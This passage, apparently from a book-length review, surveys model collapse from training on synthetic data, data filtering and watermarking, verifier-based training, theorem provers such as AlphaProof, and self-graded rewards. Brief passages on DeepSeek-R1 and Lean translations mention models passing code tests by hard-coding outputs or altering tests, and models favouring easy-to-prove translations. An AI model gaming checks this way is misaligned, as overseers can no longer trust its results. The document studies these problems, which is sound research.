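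No single percentage of real data is likely to be right for both these answers and the rephrased text studied by Kang and colleagues, who found that about 30% rephrased text works best in pre-training. Their synthetic text restated human documents and cleaned up messy pages, whereas these answers came from a model trained on the same examples, and the alternative to them was good human-made data.

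### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Some of the disagreement about collapse is over what the word means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, often unstated. The table lists each definition with earlier work that, on their reading, used or demonstrated it.

| What "collapse" means | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | "Strong Model Collapse" |
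| Error rises at all compared with real data | Alemohammad and colleagues; "Strong Model Collapse" |
| Error grows without limit | Shumailov and colleagues' bell curves; Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement regime |
| Variety shrinks to zero | Shumailov and colleagues' bell curves; Alemohammad and colleagues |
| Extra data helps less than it should | "A Tale of Tails" |
| Distinct groups in the data vanish or merge | Alemohammad and colleagues |
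| Rare cases vanish | Shumailov and colleagues |
| The model produces things that real data would never contain | Shumailov and colleagues' language models; Alemohammad and colleagues |

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' image experiments, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

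The definition of collapse can also change within a single paper. The 2023 preprint of the *Nature* study defines it as losing the tails and then merging distinct groups. In the preprint's language-model experiment, perplexity rose, fell back, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result fits neither part of that definition. It does count as collapse under the last definition in the table, because later models produced text the first would never have written. In the bell-curve example, the average error grows without limit because the fitted mean wanders. The tails also disappear, but that doesn't cause the growth.

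*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proposes a definition that would cover many cases. Under this definition, a model collapses if, after enough generations, its parameters are almost certain to be wrong by at least some fixed amount, however large the samples were. The definition uses the probability of failure in a single chain of generations because a developer trains only one chain and can't average over thousands. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) observes that the field still has no general definition.

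How soon to expect collapse also depends on how it is defined. Shumailov and colleagues' chains eventually end with a single category. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the expected number of generations before this happens is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. By this calculation, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing this kind of collapse. Rare items can disappear much sooner, so the calculation is reassuring only about total collapse.

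Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They also expect models to lose some rare material, but don't know how much or how fast. The forecast assumes conditions they consider realistic, including growing datasets, improving filters and old data that stays available. It therefore depends on a judgment about which experiments resemble practice, and the same Stanford group produced much of the evidence for accumulation. But the evidence supports both the limited error and the loss of rare material, as the faces without glasses illustrate.

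### Why bounded error is a weak guarantee

Developers collect more data to make models better. A limit on the error only stops models from getting much worse, so it is a low standard, as Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), of Google Research, show in *Learning from Synthetic Data*.

They consider a learner that estimates an average from batches of data and can't tell which items are synthetic. If every batch is real, the squared error after $t$ batches is $1/t$ times the error after one, so 100 batches reduce it to 1%. If only the first batch is real and the learner averages everything, the error rises towards 1.64 times its starting value, as in the regression example. Accumulating synthetic data is much better than replacing real data with it, but in this example it is worse than ignoring every batch after the first, which would leave the error at its starting value.

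That conclusion applies to unfiltered samples from a model's own distribution. A rewritten document or a program that has passed its tests can add information the model lacked.

### How little real data prevents total collapse

Fresh real data changes the result, and in simple models a tiny amount is enough to prevent total collapse. Suppose that each generation fits a bell curve to $n$ points and then discards them. All but one of the points come from the previous curve, and the remaining one is a new real observation. Let the real variance be 1, let $s$ be the average fitted variance, and let $m$ be the average squared error of the fitted mean. For large $n$, maximum likelihood changes them in each generation by about

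$$\Delta s \approx \frac{1 + m - 2s}{n}, \qquad \Delta m \approx \frac{s - 2m}{n}$$

Both changes are zero when $s = \tfrac23$ and $m = \tfrac13$. The curve ends up somewhat too narrow on average, but it can't remain a spike because the next real observation will widen it again. Similarly, a category that has vanished will return when a real example of it appears.

The observation has to be new in each generation. If the developer kept reusing the same one, the curve would gradually shrink onto that point.

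A model that avoids collapse in this way may still be poor. A squared error of one-third is the same as from averaging three real observations. After 1,000 generations, the developer has collected 1,000 real observations, and keeping and averaging them all would have reduced the error to one-thousandth. This example also has only two parameters. A language model has to learn millions of separate facts, and one real document per generation could refresh only a few.

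### How much real data allows continued improvement

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a case closer to the web, in which real data keeps arriving and nothing is discarded. In each round, new real data and new samples from the latest model join the pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool. They call this contaminated recursive training. Let $r$ be the real share of the new data, and suppose that on clean data the model's distance from the true distribution would shrink in proportion to $t^{-p}$ after $t$ rounds. They prove that with contamination the distance shrinks at least as fast as

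$$t^{-\min(p,\,r)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $p$ and $r$ are equal. The model therefore keeps improving as long as some fixed share of the new data is real, but too small a share slows the guaranteed rate.

The slowdown can be severe. For example, at $p = 0.5$, a common rate in statistics, four times as much clean data halves the error. At that rate, if more than half of the new data is real, the guaranteed rate matches the clean-data rate. If 10% is real, the guaranteed rate is $t^{-0.1}$, and halving the error takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many rounds. The model still converges on the truth in principle, but no developer would train for enough rounds to benefit.

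Amin and colleagues found that, for estimating an average, the squared error shrinks like $1/t$ if at least half of the new data is real, and like $1/t^{2r}$ otherwise. Taking square roots gives the same two rates as Wang, Niu and Li's formula with $p = 0.5$. Amin and colleagues calculated the error itself, up to a constant factor, so the error does shrink more slowly when less than half of the new data is real, and the slower rate is not just a weakness of the proof.

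For some tasks, however, they found that improvement can stop altogether. They studied a learner that must find a cut-off, such as the temperature above which a machine fails. In each round, it picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on its data. If more than half of the new labels come from earlier models, its error can stall at a fixed level even though true labels keep arriving.

The two results are compatible because the learners respond differently to mixed evidence. Suppose 60% of the labels near some temperature repeat the last model's mistake and 40% are correct. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data will give the correct answer 40% of the time, so the next batch will contain more correct labels than the last. A model that has to choose one answer will choose the majority's and repeat the mistake every time. A language model sampled at full temperature is more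 like the first, and one set to favour its most probable answer is more like the second. This may help explain why low sampling temperatures made the TinyStories models decline faster.

Amin and colleagues prove that other learning methods can overcome any level of contamination in such tasks, but their proof does not account for how much computation these methods need, so it does not show that a developer could use them.

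Wang and colleagues also tested their theory on a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it for 50 rounds, each on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on real articles steadily worsened. With 10% new real text in each round, its output stayed varied and its perplexity kept improving. In the *Nature* experiment, keeping a random 10% of the original text only limited the decline. Fresh text may be more valuable than repeated text, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

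Each model in this test started training from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised an earlier analysis for assuming the same thing, because they knew of no leading model trained that way. Starting from a predecessor also preserves some of what earlier models learned from real data, which probably makes the loop more stable than retraining from scratch would.

The theory leaves out several features of real training, some of which Wang and colleagues list. Its assumptions don't directly cover cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise. It treats every text as either real or synthetic, although people increasingly write and edit with AI. It also assumes that all model output goes into the next dataset, although people choose what to publish and developers choose what to keep. This selection could reduce the damage or increase it. Finally, the theory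 assumes that the truth never changes. Because the world does change, something that takes a model 1,024 times as many rounds to learn may be out of date by the time the model has learned it.

### Which regime the web is in

The web accumulates text, because new pages don't delete old ones. But for subjects too recent to appear in older archives, contaminated recursive training is the closest description, and the important quantity is the real share of new text. Evidence on that share is weak. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2024 that the company's models produced about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at a thousandth of all the words people produce. Most words from either source never reach a public web page. The firm Graphite estimated that AI generated more than half of newly published online content from January 2025, which is closer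 to the figure a developer needs. If that also held for the text in training sets, the real share would be just below the level at which the theory predicts a slowdown for $p = 0.5$.

It may not hold for that text. Developers filter and deduplicate what they collect, and mass-produced pages are probably easier to remove than good ones. Detection also introduces errors. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 12.5% of all pages if 10% were AI-written, and 42.5% if half were. Researchers can correct such an estimate if they know the error rates, but those rates change with each new model and each new way of editing its output. Pages that a person drafted and a model polished can't be correctly labeled as either human or AI-written.

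The answer also differs by subject and language. A widely reported election produces a lot of human writing, while a new software library may have one page of official documentation and hundreds of generated tutorials based on it. An average for the whole web would not show these differences, and the subjects with the least human writing are most at risk of degradation.

### What filtering and watermarking can do

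If developers could identify real data perfectly, contamination would hardly matter. Even if only 10% of the data were real, they could discard the rest and improve at the same rate as with uncontaminated data. Halving the error would then take four times as many rounds, instead of 1,024 times as many.

Even an imperfect filter could help a great deal. If the same imaginary detector screened 1,000 new pages, 100 of them human, it would keep 95 human pages and 180 AI-written ones, raising the real share from 10% to about 35%. If the formula applied unchanged to the filtered data, halving the error would take between seven and eight times as many rounds.

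The formula doesn't apply unchanged, because filters make systematic mistakes. If a detector tends to reject human writing in a plain, repetitive style, the remaining "real" data will lack it. Wang and colleagues prove that when real data has a constant bias, the models converge on the biased distribution instead of the true one. If developers gradually correct the bias, the models can still approach the true distribution, but no faster than the bias shrinks. A strict filter can therefore keep out synthetic text but also remove some of the tails it was meant to preserve.

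Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's output so that software can recognise the text later. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) examines how useful it is to know which text a model generated. It uses a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals sentences from it one at a time. The program must reach a point after which everything it produces is new and correct. In the paper's version, the opponent may also show the program its own earlier outputs, including wrong ones, without identifying them as such.

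Whether these replays do lasting harm depends on what the program must achieve. If it could succeed without replays after a fixed number of examples, the same number for every language, then replays make no difference. Under weaker standards of success, replays can make an otherwise solvable problem impossible.

A version in which the program must name a language shows the difficulty. It succeeds if it eventually names only languages that contain nothing false. The "sentences" are whole numbers, and there are four possible languages:

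- zero, all negative numbers, and 1
- zero, all negative numbers, and 2
- zero, all positive numbers, and −1
- zero, all positive numbers, and −2

Suppose the opponent shows 0, which fits all four languages, and the program guesses the language with the negative numbers and 1. The opponent then shows −1 and −2, followed by every positive number. The language must be one of the last two, so one of the negative numbers is genuine and the other is a replay from the program's wrong guess. The program can't tell which is which from the numbers alone, however long the game continues. It could tell immediately if each number were reliably labeled as genuine or replayed.

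Where success is possible, Racca and colleagues use two strategies. The program ignores any example that matches its own earlier output, which corresponds to filtering by watermark or origin. It also avoids producing certain sentences that would distinguish one language from another, so any that appear must be genuine. A developer might similarly stop a model from generating text on a subject where it most needs to learn from people. This would make the model's output less varied, which could be a serious drawback for a general-purpose model.

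These strategies depend on exact matches. Racca and colleagues' program can recognise its own outputs because they come back unchanged, while generated text on the web comes back paraphrased, edited or mixed with human writing, or comes from another company's model. Watermarks may not survive heavy editing, and they can't identify text from developers who don't use them. The most dependable evidence that a person wrote something is a record made when the text was created or collected, such as a dated archive from before 2023. For newer text, developers would have to start keeping such records now, because the records can't be reliably reconstructed later.

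## What automatic checking adds, with mathematics as the main case

A developer may be able to check whether a proof is correct even without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. If so, its origin matters much less. Rejecting incorrect examples also changes what the next model learns, so repeated training on model output can improve models that would otherwise get worse.

### How rejecting samples adds information

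Suppose a model produces item $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and a verifier accepts that item with probability $a(x)$. The accepted items then follow the distribution

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,a(y)}$$

and the next model learns from $q$ instead of $p$. For example, take a model that answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 80% of the accepted answers are correct. If the next model reproduces that proportion and the developer filters its answers in the same way, the share rises to about 97%. The models wrote every answer, but the verdicts carried information about which answers to keep. They are the outside signal $S$ in the version of the data-processing inequality that allows for one.

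The formula also implies that filtering can't produce an answer the model never writes, because $q(x)$ is zero wherever $p(x)$ is. Filtering can't remove a mistake that the verifier always misses, either. Suppose 30% of the answers are correct, 10% contain such a mistake, and the verifier rejects the other 60%. After one round, 75% of the accepted answers are correct and 25% contain the mistake, and further rounds won't change those percentages.

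A verifier doesn't have to be very good to help. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports a test in which a model learned arithmetic from another model's answers. Without checking, the student did worse than the model that generated its data, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. The paper scores the quality of selection from 0.5 for random choice to 1 for a perfect verifier. With 10 million examples, the student began to do better than the generator at a score of about 0.6. The test covered only one round of training, though, and a weak verifier may do more harm over many rounds.

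### Where repeated checking leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) studies many rounds of training with an imperfect verifier. Its theory uses linear regression, in which a label $y$ equals $x^{\top}\theta^{*}$ plus noise, and the learner estimates the true parameters $\theta^{*}$. The first estimate comes from real data. In each later round, the latest model generates labels, the verifier accepts or rejects each example, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones.

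The verifier has its own imperfect estimate of the parameters, $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts an example if

$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

where a smaller $r$ makes it stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The learner never sees $\theta_c$, only the verdicts. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^{*}$ is the verifier's bias.

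In a single round, checking reduces one kind of error and may add another. Consider one parameter, with label noise of variance 1, and let $E_0$ be the squared error of the estimate from real data. After a round with $n_1$ accepted examples, the error is roughly

$$E_1 \approx \frac{m}{n_1} + m^2 E_0 + b^2$$

if one leaves out a term that depends on both the bias and the real data. Here $m$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the filter narrows the spread of the estimates, and $b$ is the shift that the verifier's bias causes in that round. If $E_0 = 0.01$, $m = 0.5$ and $n_1 = 1{,}000$, the first two terms add up to 0.003. The round therefore helps as long as $b$ is below about 0.08.

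Over many rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$. Yi and colleagues prove that

$$D_k \;\le\; \rho^{2k} D_0 + \sigma^2 p \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}}$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $p$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n_{k-i}$ is the number of accepted examples per direction in round $k-i$. The first term shrinks by a constant factor each round. The second, which comes from sampling noise, disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate in any direction, so each round only adds noise, as in the random walk behind model collapse.

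A small example shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.2 and the model's first estimate is 9, and each round removes a fifth of the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. After eight rounds the model's estimate is 9.999, but further rounds move it past the true value towards 10.2. A developer would need some other measure of the truth to know when to stop.

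Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A second network served as the verifier, and for each digit they kept the 10% of images it rated most likely to be real. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Quality fell sharply without the verifier. With it, the best retrained generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images.

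The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, so its verdicts passed on information from images the generator never saw. The result therefore doesn't show that 500 real images were almost as good as 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or even got worse.

The same is true of their language experiment, in which a small model summarised news articles. Over 15 rounds, Yi and colleagues kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved and then levelled off, while the unfiltered version fluctuated around its starting score.

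Checking doesn't protect the tails of the distribution either. Yi and colleagues found that their digit verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder to generate. They had to select the top images separately for each digit to keep the easy digits from crowding out the others.

### Why mathematics suits automatic checking

Mathematics has verifiers with almost no bias. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician or a model writes a precise statement and then a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Apart from rare bugs, the kernel never accepts an invalid proof. A language model may rarely write a correct long proof, but one success in a thousand attempts is enough, because Lean can identify it.

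A developer also needs statements for the checker to check, and people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. To get around this shortage, DeepMind has tried generating theorems from random figures in geometry and translating human-written problems into Lean in other fields of mathematics.

### AlphaGeometry: theorems from random figures

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind announced in January 2024, learned from synthetic theorems, without human proofs. To make these theorems, a program first draws a random figure of points, lines and circles. A deduction engine then applies rules of geometry, such as the rule that two triangles with equal sides have equal angles, until nothing new follows. Each fact it reaches is a theorem about the figure. The program traces each theorem back through the deductions and keeps only the parts of the figure needed for its proof.

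Some of these proofs use a point that the theorem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has equal angles opposite them, one can add the midpoint of the third side and connect it to the opposite corner. This divides the triangle into two halves with equal sides, and therefore equal angles. The deduction engine's rules never introduce new points, so DeepMind trained a language model to suggest them. When AlphaGeometry's engine can't find a proof, the language model adds a point, the engine deduces everything that follows, and the two alternate until they find a proof or run out of time.

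The process produced about 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of those proofs needed an added point or line. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The best earlier program had solved 10 of them.

DeepMind didn't have to filter out false theorems, because valid rules applied to a real figure produce only true ones. As in Go, the rules determine the answers and computation finds them. The method depends on having a compact set of rules that a program can apply exhaustively, and few other branches of mathematics have one.

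### AlphaProof: translated problems and checked proofs

AlphaProof works in Lean, so it can attempt problems from any branch of mathematics that people can express there. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature*, describe the system, and David Silver is the last of the listed authors. The method has four steps:

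1. A language model translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a process called autoformalization. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements.
2. A network searches for a proof or disproof of each statement. It proposes possible next steps and estimates how promising each position is, much as AlphaZero does with moves. After each step, Lean reports what remains to be proved.
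3. The network trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, which helps it prove harder statements in the next round.
4. For an especially hard problem, the system generates a large number of variants, such as special cases and generalisations. It practises on these until it can prove the original.

Because of the last step, AlphaProof keeps training during the test. A problem about all whole numbers might have easier variants about even numbers or powers of two. A network that never solves the original learns nothing from it, but it can learn from a variant it sometimes solves.

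Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of AlphaGeometry, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof solved three of the six and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was worth a silver medal, one point short of gold. The comparison with students is loose because the result took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while contestants get nine hours over two days. People also translated the six problems into Lean by hand, so the score doesn't measure how well the whole process would work without them.

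AlphaProof depends more on human data than AlphaGo Zero did. It generates its own proofs, but most of the problems it learns from began as problems written by people, and these determine which parts of mathematics it explores. Other systems invent theorems as well as proofs. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) notes that these theorems can become needlessly complicated.

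### DeepSeek-R1: checking only the final answer

When developers train general-purpose language models, few check whole proofs, and most check only whether the final answer matches a known one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed how much this simpler check can achieve with R1, a model it released in January 2025.

In R1-Zero, the purest version, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. For mathematics, the model had to give its answer in a set format so that a simple program could compare it with the correct one. For code, a program ran tests on what the model wrote. DeepSeek trained the model on these scores with the group-relative method described earlier. It chose not to use a neural reward model because the model in training might learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

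According to DeepSeek's first report, this training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also reasoned at much greater length and began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. These habits became more common because answers that used them were more often correct, although the score did not reward the habits directly.

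However, R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and it mixed languages, which the final-answer check did nothing to discourage. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

The check also gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound argument. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so one random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this problem by reading models' reasoning on questions they rarely got right. On the school-level test GSM8K, a model without reinforcement learning solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its correct answers had valid reasoning. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 23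 of 25.

On AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six, so most of these successes were not pure luck. But a question passed this test if at least one answer had valid reasoning. The figures therefore don't show how many of the other correct answers relied on mistaken reasoning, and training rewards all correct answers equally.

Tests for code leave a similar gap. A program can pass without doing what the user wanted, either by hard-coding the expected output for each test input or by altering the tests if it has access to them.

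### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A complete Lean proof rules out lucky guesses, but only for the statement written in Lean. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, the proof can be valid without solving that problem.

Small details can change what a statement means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The rule $(a-b)+b=a$ holds in ordinary arithmetic but fails in Lean if the translator declares $a$ and $b$ as natural numbers, because 2 − 3 + 3 then gives 3. Other mistakes make a hard problem trivial. If a translation accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because everything follows from a contradiction.

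These errors are common in machine-translated problems. For *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 problems from a public collection of automatic translations, mostly of school and undergraduate mathematics. They removed those that GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, judged impossible to prove because of a translation error. This removed about a third of the problems, leaving 3,323.

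More than a third of the translations could be faulty, because this filter targeted only statements that can't be proved. It would keep a translation that made the problem easier or turned it into a different but true statement. GPT-5 mini may also have misjudged some problems in either direction, since no proof checker can confirm that a formal statement means the same thing as an English sentence.

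Bad translations do less harm in training than one might expect from these figures. An unprovable statement wastes computation, but Lean won't accept a false proof of it, so the model doesn't learn one. Disproving the statement can also be a useful exercise. A trivial statement teaches little, but its proof is still valid. The risk is greater if one model both writes the translations and is rewarded for proving them, because training would favour translations that are easy to prove.

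A mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version matters more to people who want to use the result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean version. The problem is one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two versions and found differences, described in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). In Lemma 8.6, for example, the Lean code assumes stronger limits on how fast certain functions change than the written proof does, so the written lemma claims more than Lean has checked.

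According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is probably still correct, but a mathematician who studies the written proof can't rely on Lean to have checked each step.

*Unit* (2026), which presents a program for checking formal proofs, suggests organising the code so that each named idea and lemma corresponds to one in the written argument. This would make errors easier to find, but a person would still have to compare the two. The paper doesn't present it as an automatic test of whether the translation is correct.

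### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The release included Lean proofs for many of the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

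The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims. A faithful Lean proof could not have contained the wrong sign. The episode also shows how an unchecked error spreads when one generated result builds on another, the same process that worries researchers who study model collapse.

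Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the error rate can't be estimated from them, because few people could have read much of the release by then. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one of those seven had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

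OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller set of results. It said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. The hundreds of manuscripts were produced faster than they could be formally checked, and mathematicians were left to examine the unchecked ones. A developer who trained the next model on all 722 would be mixing checked and unchecked synthetic data.

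### New ability or greater reliability

Developers agree that training on checked answers raises scores. They disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This matters for the claim that self-generated experience can take a model beyond human data. If training only improves reliability, what the model can solve is still limited by its pre-training, which relies on human text.

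Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for that limit. One of them, Andrew Zhao, also led the work on Absolute Zero. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each one many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

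$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. On a single attempt, average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%. If the models get 256 attempts at each problem and need only one success, the base model's average is about 96%, while the trained model's can't exceed 50% because it never solves B.

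Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. They tested Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all of which other researchers had trained on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. They found similar results on visual problems and on coding problems, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test by guessing.

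They also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already have produced it. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results, but distillation from a stronger model enlarged the set of problems that a model could solve. This fits the theory of filtering, since a verdict can only select among answers that the model writes, while a teacher can supply answers that the model would never write.

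It's less clear that the result sets a limit on ability. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce every proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how unlikely a solution must be before we say the model can't find it. In practice, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise the correct answer.

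Training in stages could also let a model solve problems it would almost never have solved before, even if each stage only makes its existing skills more reliable. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so a developer would probably never see a success to reward. But if the model first trains on shorter proofs and its accuracy on each step rises to 90%, it will complete the long proof about 12% of the time. AlphaProof's practice on variants relies on the same idea.

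In 2025, researchers at Nvidia tested whether longer training would change the result. They used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. A KL penalty kept the model near a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer one so that the model could keep changing. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded reliably where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tasks where the starting model was already strong, the trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared when both were allowed many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found.

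More recent work suggests that problem order and training method also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned progression of problems, or curriculum, can take a model beyond its base version. Bailey and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods on their 3,323 Lean problems. A group-relative method did worst because the model's outputs lost their variety. The best method trained only on correct proofs of problems that the model solved at most half the time. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from training that keeps reinforcing solutions the model already finds easily.

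The evidence supports a limited version of both views. Short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable and can narrow the range of problems it can solve. Longer training on varied problems of suitable difficulty can extend that range, at least where a verifier can detect partial progress or easier cases. The models in these experiments were small by current standards, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

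OpenAI's results on open problems show that a model can produce proofs that weren't in any training data. But they don't show how much of that ability came from self-training with automatic checking. The model is unreleased, so outsiders can't test how many attempts its base version needs on the same problems.

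## Whether a model can grade its own answers

The proof checker Lean and an answer key are both separate from the model being graded. Many questions can't be checked with either, so researchers have tried computing the training score from the model's own behaviour. They call this score an intrinsic reward. If the method worked, a developer could train a model on any question, including those nobody has answered.

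Two ideas make it plausible that a model can grade its own answers. First, judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone stuck on a crossword clue can still tell whether a suggested word fits. *Beyond Model Collapse* assumes this of both people and machines. Second, a model's most common answer is usually right, because correct answers agree with each other while mistakes tend to differ. If a model solves a problem only 30% of the time, choosing its most common answer over many attempts can still give the right one, provided no single wrong answer comes up more often.

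### Rewards from agreement and from confidence

For the majority-vote reward, the model writes several answers to one problem. If $a(y)$ is the final result in answer $y$, and $\hat a$ is the most common result, then

$$r_{\text{vote}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Confidence rewards don't need a vote. Two of the simplest are the probability of the whole answer and the average log-probability of its tokens:

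$$r_{\text{prob}}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t), \qquad r_{\text{log}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave token $t$ when generating it. Other versions score the model's whole next-token distribution at each position. One rewards low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token. Another, self-certainty, rewards a large KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

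The best-known early success used voting. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test problems themselves, without the answers. They report results close to those from training on the correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with TTRL, gives figures for the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. A vote among 1,024 answers from the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math got 50.8% of the problems right. After training with TTRL, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For a smaller version, the corresponding figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

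A model rewarded only for agreeing with its own majority vote can still become more accurate than the vote it started with. Practice on one problem can change the model's answers to another, and then the majority changes too. The rewards can also be more accurate than the vote. Suppose that 5 of 16 answers share a wrong result and the other 11 each give a different wrong result. The vote picks a wrong answer, but 11 of the 16 rewards are still correct, because those 11 answers are wrong and receive a zero.

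### Nine wrong answers against seven right ones

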